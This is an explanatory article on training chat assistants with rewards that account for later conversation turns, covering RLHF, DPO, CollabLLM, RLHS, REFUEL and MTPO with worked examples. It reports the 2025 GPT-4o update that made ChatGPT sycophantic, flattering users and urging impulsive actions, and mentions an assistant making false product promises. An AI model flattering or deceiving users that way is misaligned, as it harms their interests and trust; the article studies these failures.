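# Scoring a chatbot's reply by its later consequences for the conversation

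## What does it mean to score a reply by what happens later?

Companies that build chat assistants train them partly on ratings. A person or another language model rates a reply, and training makes highly rated kinds of reply more likely. The rating usually comes before anyone knows what the reply leads to, such as whether the user has to correct it, whether the advice works, or whether the conversation makes progress. A *next-turn reward* scores a reply based only on the conversation so far and the reply itself. A *future-aware reward* scores the reply by how the conversation goes, or is likely to go, after it.

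The difference shows most clearly when a request is ambiguous. *COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a user, played by a language model, asks for a Python function that tokenizes a text file, that is, splits it into words, using a language-processing library called NLTK. The request doesn't specify details such as which tokenizer to use. One assistant guesses and writes a complete function that also converts the text to lower case and removes punctuation and common words, none of which the user mentioned. A second assistant asks what the user wants before writing any code. The user goes on to correct the first assistant's guesses, but that assistant's final code is still wrong, while the second assistant's code passes every test.

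### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The usual way to train on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning adjusts a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation, so that its actions lead to more reward. In a chat assistant, the policy is the language model itself, the situation is the conversation so far, and the action is a reply.

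Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern at OpenAI with a model called InstructGPT, whose recipe ChatGPT later followed. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote model answers to prompts, and fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate these answers. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine replies to the same prompt. Each ranking breaks down into *preference pairs*: a prompt, a reply that the labeler preferred, and one that the labeler liked less. On these pairs the team trained a *reward model*, a language model that outputs a single number for a prompt and a reply instead of text. The number r has a precise meaning only in comparisons:

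P(labeler prefers reply A to reply B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a reward higher by 1 gives about 73%, and a reward higher by 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts r to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. Any two labelers agreed on about 73% of comparisons.

In the last step the policy writes replies to a further set of prompts and the reward model scores them. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then raises the probability of replies that did better than expected and lowers that of the rest, in small steps so that no single batch changes the policy too much. PPO pushes up this quantity:

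average reward − β × distance from the starting model

The distance is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have shifted, and β sets the strength of the penalty for that shift. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates what people like. Without it, the policy tends to produce replies that the reward model scores highly but that read badly.

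PPO is complex and needs a lot of tuning. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, removes the need for a separate reward model. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of multi-turn conversation research, describes DPO as converting RLHF into supervised classification. For each preference pair, training makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one, measuring both probabilities against the starting model's. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that DPO solves the same optimization problem as RLHF with fewer components.

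Human raters are slow and expensive, so many teams now use an *LLM judge*, a language model prompted to score a reply or to pick the better of two. PPO can train on any score and DPO can train on any preference pair, regardless of the source. A researcher can therefore replace the next-turn reward with one that accounts for later turns, without changing the rest of the training.

### What the rating leaves out

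Ouyang and colleagues call their setup a bandit environment. The model replies to a prompt, the reward model scores the reply, and the episode ends. Lambert still presents this as the standard form of RLHF in the November 2026 edition, with training drawing the next prompt from a dataset regardless of the previous reply.

Long conversations in the training data do not change this by themselves. Gao, Zhan and colleagues point out in *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) that the simplest way to fit a dialogue into the scheme is to train on its last turn and supply everything earlier as context. The model is then never trained on what happens after its reply. PPO's value function does estimate how much reward is still to come, but in this setup the estimate stops at the end of the reply.

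Such a reward is short-sighted, or *myopic*, because nothing that happens after the reply can alter it. It would carry the same information as a future-aware reward if raters could foresee how each conversation would end and scored replies accordingly, but they have to guess, usually about a stranger. Most of InstructGPT's prompts came from customers, and the labelers were told to infer the customer's intent as best they could and to skip tasks that were very unclear. Skipping those tasks removes from the data some of the cases in which a clarifying question would help. For a time the labelers also marked whether a reply was potentially harmful, but Ouyang and colleagues dropped that item because it required too much speculation about how people would end up using the text.

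Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this difficulty explains why assistants so rarely ask. A rater who compares a full answer with a clarifying question cannot see how the user would have replied to the question, and may prefer a complete answer that presumes what the user meant. The behaviour is easier to document than its cause. GPT-4 and Gemini each answered an ambiguous question about "football" by assuming one meaning of the word. In a test by Wu and colleagues, GPT-4o asked for clarification on only about 15% of ambiguous questions. They also had an LLM judge rate the immediate helpfulness of the two replies to the tokenizing request, and it favoured the guess, which looked more complete.

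Short-term approval can do more damage than a badly specified function. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more prone to *sycophancy*, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, besides flattering people, the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

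Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before the launch, offline evaluations looked good, and a small number of users in a trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response. In its first public account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

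This was not a controlled experiment, since OpenAI made several changes at once, and it called its diagnosis an early assessment. According to its general description of its training, all its reward signals rate individual responses, including the main one that had kept sycophancy down. A next-turn reward therefore need not make a model sycophantic; much depends on what the rater looks for. Still, OpenAI used users' immediate approval both in training and in deciding to launch, and that approval did not reveal the fault either time, though OpenAI recognised it within days of release.

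### The value of a reply

Reinforcement learning has a standard quantity for what these ratings miss. The *action value*, written Q, is the total reward to expect after taking a given action in a given situation. For a conversation it reads:

Q(history, reply) = the expected score of the whole conversation, given the history, this reply, and the way both sides continue

"Expected" means averaged over all the ways the conversation might go, each weighted by its probability. One possible sequence of user and assistant turns is called a *continuation*.

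Suppose, for example, that 60% of the people who send the tokenizing request want every word kept and the others want common words removed. A conversation scores 1 if the user gets the right function straight away. Asking a question first lowers the score by 0.1 because it adds an exchange, and a wrong guess lowers it to 0.5 because of the corrections that follow. Guessing that the user wants every word then has Q = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, while asking has Q = 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so asking is better. If 90% of users wanted every word kept, guessing would have Q = 0.95 and would be better, so a future-aware reward does not always favour asking.

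In this definition, a reply's value depends on how both the user and the assistant continue the conversation. If one user in five is put off by the question and leaves with nothing, the value of asking drops to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and guessing is again the better choice. Asking also gains little if the assistant then ignores the answer. Q is always specific to a particular assistant and its users, so a mistake about how users behave makes the score wrong.

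Adding up next-turn rewards does not give Q. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a user wants an engaging article. An assistant can draft a decent introduction and then decent conclusions, and score highly for each, while the article as a whole is incoherent. Shani and colleagues (2024) argue in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* that feedback on an entire conversation captures effects of single replies that are hard to see at the time. They build a multi-turn version of RLHF around a Q-function for such feedback.

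To estimate Q, a developer needs a source of continuations and a judge that can score whole conversations. Real users can supply continuations, but a real conversation shows only what followed the reply the assistant gave, not what would have followed a different one. Wu and colleagues also think that collecting several human continuations for every reply during training would be too expensive to be practical. A *user simulator*, a language model that writes the user's turns, can restart the conversation from the same point as often as needed, but it may behave quite unlike a person. A program can judge whether code passes its tests, but most conversations have no such check, so the judge has to be a person or an LLM.

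Zhang and colleagues built a small working version of this. They took factual questions that different annotators had answered differently, and treated each answer as the one a different user wanted. If a candidate reply was a clarifying question, a simulator answered it on behalf of each user, and the assistant then replied once more. The more users ended up with the answer they wanted, the higher the original reply ranked. Ties went to the direct answer, to discourage needless questions. Models that learned from these preferences did 4 to 5% better than models that learned from standard ones on F1, which measures how closely the answers users received matched the answers they wanted. The conditions were favourable because the simulation looked only one exchange ahead and every user had a short correct answer in mind, which made replies easy to judge.

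### An early version with two simulated speakers

The idea predates today's assistants. In the 1990s, researchers were already applying reinforcement learning to dialogue systems for narrow tasks, typically with states and rewards designed by hand for each domain. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2016) brought reinforcement learning to open-ended conversation. Neural dialogue models of the time learned to predict the next line, and Li and colleagues called them shortsighted. The models often replied "I don't know", which is plausible in almost any context but discourages further conversation.

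Li and colleagues had two simulated speakers talk to each other for up to five turns, starting from a line of film or television dialogue. Each turn earned a reward with three components, weighted 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The first was higher when the turn was unlikely to draw one of eight stock dull responses, the second penalized a speaker for repeating its own previous turn, and the third measured how well the turn fitted the ones before it. Training maximized the sum of these rewards over the simulated conversation, so a turn could also earn credit for leading to higher-scoring turns later.

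Li's doctoral thesis, *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), restates the work and its results. When human judges compared single replies, the new model won 40% of the comparisons against a strong earlier model and lost 36%. When judges compared simulated five-turn conversations, it won 72% and lost 12%. Rating one reply at a time would have missed most of the benefit. The simulated conversations also ran longer before they went stale, averaging 4.48 turns against 3.40 for the earlier model. That figure deserves less weight because the test for staleness used a list of eight dull phrases, much like the reward, and so partly measured what the model was trained to do.

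The simulated speakers had no task to finish, so a good conversation was largely one that kept going. The hand-written reward penalized repetition only between consecutive turns of the same speaker, and the model took only the last two turns into account, so some pairs of speakers got stuck in a loop of asking each other's name and age. The thesis acknowledges that no manually defined reward could cover everything that makes a conversation good, and that rewards from real people would be better but are costly and hard to scale up.

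### Two ways of using the future

Large language models can now simulate a user with a goal and rate a long conversation when no formula exists for measuring its quality. Recent work uses these abilities in two ways.

One way is to simulate how the conversation might continue and score the results. CollabLLM, a method from Wu and colleagues, has a language model play the user for a few turns after a reply, then rewards the reply with the average score of the resulting conversations. In the tokenizing example, the simulated user either answers the question or complains about the guess, and the score accounts for the final code.

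The other way is to keep the judge's rating but postpone it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an *immediate rating*, given at the end of the interaction before its consequences are known, from a *hindsight rating*, given after the judge has seen real or simulated consequences. Its method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, simulates what happens after the user acts on the assistant's advice. For the tokenizing request, the judge would rate the assistant only after learning that the user ran the function and found words missing from the output.

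The two methods consider different periods after a reply, so they are suited to detecting different faults. CollabLLM considers the rest of the conversation, where a poor reply leads to confusion, corrections and wasted turns. RLHS also considers what happens afterward, such as a shopper discovering that the new television lacks a feature the assistant had promised. A simulated user who believes a false promise may remain content to the last turn, so a score based only on the conversation can miss the deception unless the judge has a correct answer to compare against. However, a score based on the purchase gives only indirect guidance on whether the assistant should have asked a question three turns earlier.

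## How is a reply scored from simulated continuations?

The simplest way to score a reply by its consequences is to simulate a single exchange after it. Zhang and colleagues did this for clarifying questions, with a method they call double-turn preferences.

### One exchange ahead

The queries came from two datasets. NQ-Open consists of real Google searches, for which up to five annotators each picked an answer from Wikipedia. AmbigQA adds answers for other readings of the ambiguous searches, which are just over half of the total. Each distinct answer represents one simulated user. The simulator receives that user's expected answer when it responds to a clarifying question, and a program then checks whether the assistant's final answer matches it exactly. The clarifying question's score is the share of users who got their answer.

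A direct answer needs no simulation, because its score is the share of users whose expected answer it matches. Suppose four people send the same query. A clarifying question that leads to the right answer for three of them scores 0.75, and a direct answer that is right for two scores 0.5, so the question ranks higher. If all four meant the same thing and both replies succeed, both score 1 and the direct answer ranks higher under the tie-breaking rule. DPO then trains the assistant on the resulting pairs.

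A simulator that knows the expected answer could reveal it. In the evaluation, GPT-4 played the users, and Zhang and colleagues counted a case as a failure if the user's response contained the expected answer or if GPT-4 judged that the clarifying question missed the ambiguity. For training, they used their own simulator, partly to save money and partly to keep the assistant from adapting to one particular simulator.

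They compared three ways of ranking candidate questions for DPO. One used an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million next-turn preferences. The other two simulated the user's response. "Likelihood" ranked a question by how probable that response made the expected answers, and "match" used the exact-match score above. The table gives F1 on the full AmbigQA test set.

| Base model | Next-turn reward model | Likelihood | Match |
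|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 28.3 | 27.2 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 30.9 | 35.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma (7B) | 29.5 | 31.5 | 33.9 |

Matching beat the next-turn reward model by 4.4 to 5.6 points. With Llama 2, likelihood did worse than the reward model, so whether simulating the next exchange helps depends partly on how the outcome is scored. Matching uses both the simulated exchange and the expected answers, while the reward model has neither, and the experiment cannot separate the two benefits.

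The assistants in the table always ask a question, but Zhang and colleagues also trained assistants that could choose whether to ask. The Llama 2 version asked in 56% of cases and reached an F1 of 24.3, above the 21.1 of a model that always gives its single best answer directly but well below 32.8. Its choices were modestly better than chance. On a measure that treats a direct answer as the right choice only when the query is clear and the answer would be correct, it scored 61.9%, against 55.4% for asking at random at the same rate.

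### The formula for the multiturn-aware reward

Few conversations end in a short answer that a program can check. CollabLLM extends the idea to longer tasks with its *multiturn-aware reward* (MR), which Wu and colleagues define as follows:

MR(reply | history, goal) = the average of R(history + reply + continuation | goal) over the possible continuations

This is the action value Q with the user's goal written out. The goal is what the user wants to have by the end, such as a particular kind of article or a working function, and the assistant never sees it. R is a score for the whole conversation:

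R = task success − min(λ × number of tokens, 1) + LLM judge's score

Task success compares the final product with a reference. For code, success means the program passes its tests, and for mathematics, it means an LLM judge finds that the last answer agrees with the correct one. For documents, Wu and colleagues used published articles as the goals and scored the results with BLEU, which measures how much wording two texts share. BLEU is a harsh test of writing, since a good article on the same subject could share few phrases with the original.

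The middle term penalizes the amount of text the user has to read and write, counted in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The factor λ is 0.0005 for code and mathematics and 0.0001 for documents, whose length varies more. The penalty is capped at 1, which it reaches at 2,000 tokens for code and mathematics and at 10,000 for documents.

The last term is a judge's rating, from 0 to 1, of how engaging and interactive the assistant was. Under the judge's published prompt, an assistant gets the top mark only if, among other things, it "asks all relevant questions". MR therefore rewards questions directly, through this rating, and indirectly, when the user's response leads to a better result. All three terms have the same maximum size, so a perfect rating for interactivity counts as much as solving the task.

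Wu and colleagues compared how the parts of the reward scored the two replies to the tokenizing request. On task success alone, both replies scored zero, because the guessed code was wrong and the question contained no code. With the token penalty and the judge's score added, but without any continuation, the question scored slightly higher. When the score covered two or three simulated turns, the question scored much higher, because the user's answer had allowed the assistant to write the correct function. In this example, most of the preference for asking came from the continuation rather than from a bias toward questions in the judge's score.

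### Simulating the user

Wu and colleagues estimate MR from a small sample of continuations because it is impossible to average over all of them. To simulate the user, they prompt GPT-4o-mini to play that role. The prompt is long and includes the conversation so far and the hidden goal. For a writing task, the goal is the full text of the target article, and they also instruct the model not to copy from it.

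Most of the prompt is meant to stop the model from behaving like an assistant. The simulated user should make little effort, start with vague requests, mention personal preferences, and sometimes misspell a word or get a date wrong. A simulated user who knows little about the subject may overlook the assistant's mistakes. Before each message, GPT-4o-mini writes down the solution the assistant has offered so far and how it differs from the goal. The simulated user ends the conversation when it is satisfied or decides that the assistant cannot help any further.

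The simulated user answers questions based on the hidden goal. If the assistant asks whether to remove common words from the tokenized text, the simulator can check the target function and reply accordingly. Without a goal, the simulator would have to make up a preference, and there would be no target function to compare the final code with.

The *window*, w, limits the length of each continuation. One turn is a user message and the assistant's reply, so a window of two allows at most two of each. Wu and colleagues use w = 2 and three continuations per reply for all three tasks. If the conversation is unfinished when the window ends, R applies to whatever the assistant has produced by then. With w = 0 there is no continuation, and MR becomes a next-turn reward with the same three terms.

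### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a user sends the tokenizing request, and the assistant can reply with a clarifying question or a guess. With λ = 0.0005, three continuations of each reply might score as follows.

| Reply | Task success | Tokens | Penalty | Judge's score | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask, continuation 1 | 1 | 900 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 1.45 |
| Ask, continuation 2 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 1.30 |
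| Ask, continuation 3 | 0 | 1,200 | 0.60 | 0.7 | 0.10 |
| Guess, continuation 1 | 0 | 1,500 | 0.75 | 0.4 | −0.35 |
| Guess, continuation 2 | 1 | 1,300 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| Guess, continuation 3 | 0 | 1,700 | 0.85 | 0.3 | −0.55 |

Asking scores 0.95 on average and guessing about −0.02, so training would favour asking. The judge's interactivity rating accounts for 0.40 of the 0.97 gap, task success for 0.33 and the token penalty for 0.23. The interactivity rating can therefore count for more than whether the code works. The best continuation after guessing scores 0.85 and the worst after asking scores 0.10, so a single continuation of each reply could have ranked them in the wrong order.

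The averaging has a price. Each continuation takes up to two calls to the simulator, two to the assistant and one to the judge. Three continuations take 15 calls, and writing the reply in the first place makes 16. Comparing two replies therefore takes up to 32 model calls, against four for a next-turn reward from the same judge. In general, scoring n replies with s continuations each takes up to

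n × (1 + s × (2w + 1)) calls

A third turn in the window would add six calls per reply. Later calls also take more compute than early ones, because the model has to process a longer conversation.

### From scores to training

Wu and colleagues first use MR to build training conversations, with GPT-4o as the assistant. GPT-4o writes several replies to the user's message, and MR ranks them. The best is labeled "chosen" and a lower-ranked one "rejected". The conversation is then extended by one turn from the chosen reply's simulated continuation, and the process repeats until the conversation ends. For each task, they collected 500 conversations of about five turns each. With two candidate replies per turn, the 2,527 turns of the mathematics set would require up to about 81,000 model calls.

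The gap in average MR between chosen and rejected replies was much smaller for documents than for mathematics or coding. In mathematics, chosen replies averaged 0.86 and rejected ones 0.55, and in coding the averages were 0.49 and 0.21. For documents they were 0.31 and 0.25, so those pairs contain a weaker signal about which replies help.

Wu and colleagues use these conversations to train Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, either to imitate the chosen replies or with DPO on the pairs. In a further stage, Llama writes the candidate replies itself and plays the assistant in the continuations. They can then train it with PPO, using MR directly as the reward, or with DPO on newly ranked pairs, which they call online DPO.

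The online stage corrects a mismatch in the ready-made data. In the first stage, a question earns a high MR when GPT-4o uses the user's answer well, even if Llama would not. Zhang and colleagues found a related problem. In their main tests, one model asked the question and a separately trained model gave the final answer. When they merged the two into a single assistant, F1 fell by 2 to 4 points, although the merger may also have made the questions worse.

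MR also differs from double-turn preferences in how it treats uncertainty about the user. Zhang and colleagues average over everyone who might have sent a query before comparing the replies, while CollabLLM scores replies against one goal at a time. Scoring this way can lead DPO to favor the reply with the lower average score, because DPO uses only which reply scored higher, not by how much. In the earlier tokenizing example, guessing scores 1 and asking scores 0.9 for the 60% of users who want every word kept. For the rest, guessing scores 0.5 and asking scores 0.9. Asking has the higher average, but guessing scores higher in 60% of the comparisons, so DPO on those pairs would train the assistant to guess. PPO uses the size of the reward and would train it to ask. In CollabLLM, the judge's preference for questions may cancel out this bias, but then the balance between asking and guessing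 depends on how the judge's prompt defines interactivity.

verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation for a version of CollabLLM in an open-source training library, lets developers change that balance by adjusting the weight of each term. Its example for mathematics sets the token weight to 0.0001, a fifth of the value Wu and colleagues used. In the invented example, this lower weight would raise the scores to 1.36 for asking and 0.58 for guessing, and narrow the gap between them from 0.97 to 0.78. The recipe also replaces PPO and DPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that samples several replies to the same message and rewards each one by how far its score is above or below the group's average.

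### Rewarding whole conversations

A developer can also have the assistant hold complete conversations and score each one at the end, rather than simulating continuations for every reply. The training algorithm then has to divide the credit among the replies. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), a study of clarifying questions, gives every reply in a conversation the same credit. It samples four conversations for each task and applies GRPO to them as if each were one long reply. A useful question and a redundant one in the same conversation are therefore reinforced equally. If the reward penalizes wasted turns, the assistant should still learn over many conversations to ask fewer redundant questions, but this takes more samples than directly comparing alternative replies at the point where it asked.

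REFUEL, the method introduced in *Regressing the Relative Future*, makes that direct comparison. The current model talks to a simulated user for several turns. REFUEL then picks one of those turns at random and has the model write a second reply to the same history and continue the conversation to the end. A reward model scores both complete conversations. The difference between the two scores is an unbiased estimate of the difference in Q between the two replies. Any single estimate may be far off, but the errors average out over many pairs.

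Training then adjusts the model to bring the two sides of this relation as close together as possible:

(1/η) × (change in log-probability of reply A − change in log-probability of reply B) = score of A's conversation − score of B's conversation

η sets how strongly a given difference affects the model. If η = 1 and the difference is 0.5, training aims to raise the odds of writing A instead of B by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65. Because REFUEL uses the size of the difference, it avoids DPO's problem with one-goal comparisons.

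REFUEL and CollabLLM's MR estimate the same quantity but make different trade-offs. REFUEL uses one continuation per reply where CollabLLM uses three, so each of REFUEL's estimates is noisier. But REFUEL runs the conversation to the end, while CollabLLM stops after two turns. REFUEL also gets its reward from a general reward model, so it needs no reference solution or hand-chosen weights.

Gao and colleagues tested REFUEL on Llama-3-8B in conversations of up to five turns, with the larger Llama-3.1-70B playing the user. GPT-4 preferred the REFUEL-trained model's replies to the original model's in 56.6% of cases, averaged over the five turns. A closely matched method that trained only the last turn of each conversation, and so never learned from what followed a reply, reached 54.2%. The two methods were level on the first turn and REFUEL led by nearly five points on the third and fourth, so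 the gain from looking ahead appeared only later in the conversation. With 500 test conversations, a difference of two or three points at any one turn could be due to chance.

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* does without a numerical score. In its method, multi-turn preference optimization (MTPO), a preference model compares two complete conversations and estimates the probability that one is better than the other. Apart from a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, a reply then has the value

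Q(history, reply) = the probability that this conversation, continued from here, turns out better than a new one that the current assistant holds from the start

The comparison conversation begins at the first turn, so it may have taken an entirely different course. A second model, the critic, learns to predict this value at each point in the conversation. MTPO can therefore credit individual replies differently even though the preference model only compares whole conversations.

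Shani and colleagues tested MTPO on a simulated teacher explaining a topic to a simulated student. One of their comparison methods closely resembles MR. It took two possible replies at the same point, continued the conversation after each, and then judged the results. These labels did not improve ordinary RLHF, which won 48.5% of comparisons against RLHF with labels from a judge who had to guess each reply's effect on the rest of the lesson. Training on whole conversations did better. Against RLHF with labels from the continued conversations, multi-turn RLHF won 59.2% of comparisons and MTPO won 60.4%.

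Shani and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that estimates of a reply's value go out of date as training changes the assistant, and that comparing two replies to the same history doesn't show whether a different course from the start would have been better. Outdated estimates are a problem for CollabLLM's ready-made training data but much less so for its online versions, which recompute MR with the current model. The experiment used small models of at most 3 billion parameters, and a language model supplied all the preferences, so it doesn't show how MR would compare with MTPO today. But it directly tested judging replies after simulated continuations, which had no benefit over a judge's guess.

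Recent systems mix the two approaches. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026) describes a voice assistant that uses tools and learns from comparisons at three levels. At the first level, the training pipeline compares complete conversations. At the second, it saves the conversation at important intermediate points and compares several continuations sampled from each. At the third, it compares single decisions without simulating the rest of the conversation. The pipeline must save the state of the database along with the conversation, because a tool call in one continuation may change a record that the next continuation needs in its original form.

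*Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (2026) describes a method in which the assistant tries several replies at every future turn, so the continuations form a tree. A reply's reward combines its immediate score with the average score at the ends of the branches. With three replies per turn, the tree has 9 branch ends after two turns and 27 after three. The method simulates more turns ahead for early replies than for late ones, which limits the computation when fewer turns remain.

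### Does the reward measure cause and effect?

Wu and colleagues also claim that MR estimates the causal effect of a reply, while earlier multi-turn methods, including REFUEL and multi-turn preference learning, are "fundamentally correlational". They say those methods use finished conversations to train the model to imitate replies that happened to come before a success.

Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, illustrate the difference between correlation and causation with visits to the doctor. People who see a doctor are more likely to be ill, but staying at home would not make them healthier. A correlation between a reply and a later success can also mislead if a hidden factor, called a *confounder*, influences both. Suppose human support agents can see a customer's account and ask questions mainly when it shows a difficult problem. Conversations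 with questions will then end badly more often, even if every question helped. An assistant that learned from transcripts that leave out the account might learn not to ask questions.

MR avoids this trap. It holds the history fixed, sets the reply and generates what follows, much as an experimenter would. In the notation of causal inference, it estimates

E[R | history, do(reply)]

where E stands for the average and "do" marks something that the experimenter sets instead of merely observing. However, the experiment takes place inside the simulator. It measures the effect of the reply on GPT-4o-mini in the role of a user, and the result carries over to people only as far as they would react in the same way.

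The criticism of the other methods as correlational is mistaken. REFUEL makes the same intervention as MR, since it returns to a shared history, tries a second reply and continues the conversation. Gao and colleagues describe the results as "counter-factual trajectories" in a paper that Wu and colleagues cite as an example of the correlational approach.

MTPO learns from conversations that the current model generates, without going back to an earlier turn. The model chooses each reply using the visible conversation and random sampling. The student's hidden preferences can influence the teacher's reply only through what the student has already written, which is part of the history. Once the history is fixed, no hidden factor can affect both the reply and the outcome. Schulte and Poupart show that in this situation, an ordinary average over the conversations that contain a given reply equals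 the causal effect of that reply.

They say the danger arises in offline learning, when the data come from someone who had information the learner lacks, as in the support example. Even stored conversations avoid this problem if they record all the information the earlier assistant had. The criticism about correlation therefore applies to some training on old transcripts, but it does not distinguish CollabLLM from REFUEL or MTPO.

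Wu and colleagues also say that MR captures the "counterfactual impact" of different replies, which is true in one sense of "counterfactual". Schulte and Poupart distinguish two questions. The first is what would have happened if a player had taken a shot instead of passing. The second is the same question when the player is known to have failed to score. In the second, the failure is evidence about the circumstances, and answering it requires a causal model even when an agent learns from its own actions. MR addresses only the first kind of question, because it averages over newly simulated reactions and does not use how a particular user responded to the original reply.

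MR gives a more precise signal than a single score for the whole conversation because it compares replies to the same history and averages several continuations of each. Both steps reduce the noise that the rest of the conversation adds to the comparison. REFUEL also compares replies to the same history, and neither step depends on a special claim to causality.

The formula that Wu and colleagues give in support of the causal claim is also wrong. They call it front-door adjustment, after a technique that Judea Pearl developed for estimating a causal effect from observational data despite a hidden confounder. A standard example is the effect of smoking on cancer when an unknown gene might encourage both. The technique relies on a *mediator*, something in between that carries the whole effect, such as tar in the lungs. Javidian and Valtorta (2018), in *A Proof of the Front-Door Adjustment Formula*,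 restate Pearl's result for a cause x, a mediator z and an outcome y:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) × Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) × P(x′)

The first sum runs over the possible amounts of tar, weighting each by how likely it is for a smoker. The second gives the probability of cancer at that amount of tar, averaged over smokers and non-smokers in their usual proportions, which removes the gene's influence. The formula requires that the hidden gene affect tar only through smoking, and that smoking account for any other link between tar and cancer.

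The formula in the CollabLLM appendix has a different structure:

Σ R(conversation | goal) × P(conversation | history) × P(history)

The formula has no mediator and no second sum over alternative values of the cause. More seriously, it does not include the reply, so it gives the average score of all conversations that might follow from the history, whichever reply the assistant writes. In the earlier tokenizing example, asking was worth 0.9 and guessing 0.8. If the assistant does each half of the time, the formula gives 0.85 for both replies. Wu and colleagues then drop the factor P(history), which is valid only if one takes the history as given.

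The error does not affect the trained models, because training uses the main text's definition of MR, which includes the reply. MR does not need front-door adjustment in any case. That technique is for situations in which researchers cannot set the cause themselves, and in a simulated conversation they can choose any reply.

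## Do assistants trained on simulated continuations hold better conversations?

Wu and colleagues tested CollabLLM with simulated users and with 201 people, and it did better than the model it started from in both settings. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from looking ahead, because few of the experiments include an assistant trained the same way but with a next-turn reward.

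### Tests with simulated users

Wu and colleagues compared four trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B with two untrained ones, the plain model and a prompted model that was instructed to ask clarifying questions, suggest next steps and keep its messages short. GPT-4o-mini played the users, as it had in training. The tasks came from 100 published articles, 600 coding problems and 200 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged how interactive each assistant was. All scores in the table run from 0 to 100.

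| Assistant | Documents: BLEU | Documents: interactivity | Code: pass rate | Code: interactivity | Maths: correct | Maths: interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 32.2 | 46.0 | 9.3 | 22.0 | 11.0 | 44.0 |
| Prompted model | 35.0 | 62.0 | 11.0 | 33.7 | 12.5 | 46.0 |
| Imitation of chosen replies | 35.2 | 68.0 | 11.7 | 42.0 | 13.5 | 58.0 |
| PPO | 38.5 | 78.0 | 14.0 | 40.7 | 13.0 | 52.0 |
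| DPO on ready-made pairs | 36.4 | 82.0 | 12.3 | 46.7 | 15.5 | 50.0 |
| Online DPO | 36.8 | 92.0 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.5 | 60.0 |

The 18.5% improvement in task performance reported in the abstract is the relative gain of online DPO over the prompted model, averaged over the three tasks. In absolute terms, online DPO gained 1.8 BLEU points on documents, 2 percentage points on code and 4 on mathematics. Mathematics had the largest relative gain, 32%, with 33 correct answers out of 200 instead of 25. If the two sets of results were independent, two equally good assistants would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time, and the same is true of the gap in coding. However, all four trained versions beat the prompted model on all three tasks, so chance is a less likely explanation for the overall pattern.

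Imitating the best replies added little to what a good prompt achieved. Most of the further gain came from DPO or PPO, and neither was best on every task. PPO did best on documents and code but solved only one more mathematics problem than the prompted model. Online DPO, which recomputes MR with the current model, beat DPO on pairs prepared in advance by one point or less on every task, so outdated estimates of a reply's value did little harm here.

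The trained assistants also wrote less. The one trained with online DPO used 2,370 tokens per mathematics conversation, compared with 2,900 for the prompted model, and the average reduction over the three tasks was 13.3%.

The largest reported gain is in interactivity, an average of 46.3% across three figures. One of those figures compares online DPO with the plain model instead of the higher-scoring prompted one, and correcting it lowers the average to about 44%. A bigger problem is that the judge's criteria for interactivity were also used to compute part of the training reward. These criteria favor questions, so a model trained to meet them will ask more questions whether or not they help. On the coding task, PPO had the lowest interactivity of the four trained versions but the highest pass rate. On the document task, online DPO was far more interactive than PPO, but its articles matched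 the originals less closely.

The reward also included task success and length, and the same simulator played the user in training and testing. The results show that training on MR improves what MR measures in conversations with the kind of user simulated in training.

### What the window adds

Wu and colleagues trained models for the document task on six rewards to separate the effect of looking ahead from that of training in general. Three were next-turn rewards: an LLM judge's rating of the reply's helpfulness, task success alone, and MR with a window of zero. The other three were MR with windows of one, two and three turns. They report that these three led to better documents, shorter conversations and more interactivity than the next-turn rewards, and that longer windows generally did better. They chose a window of two as a compromise between quality and cost.

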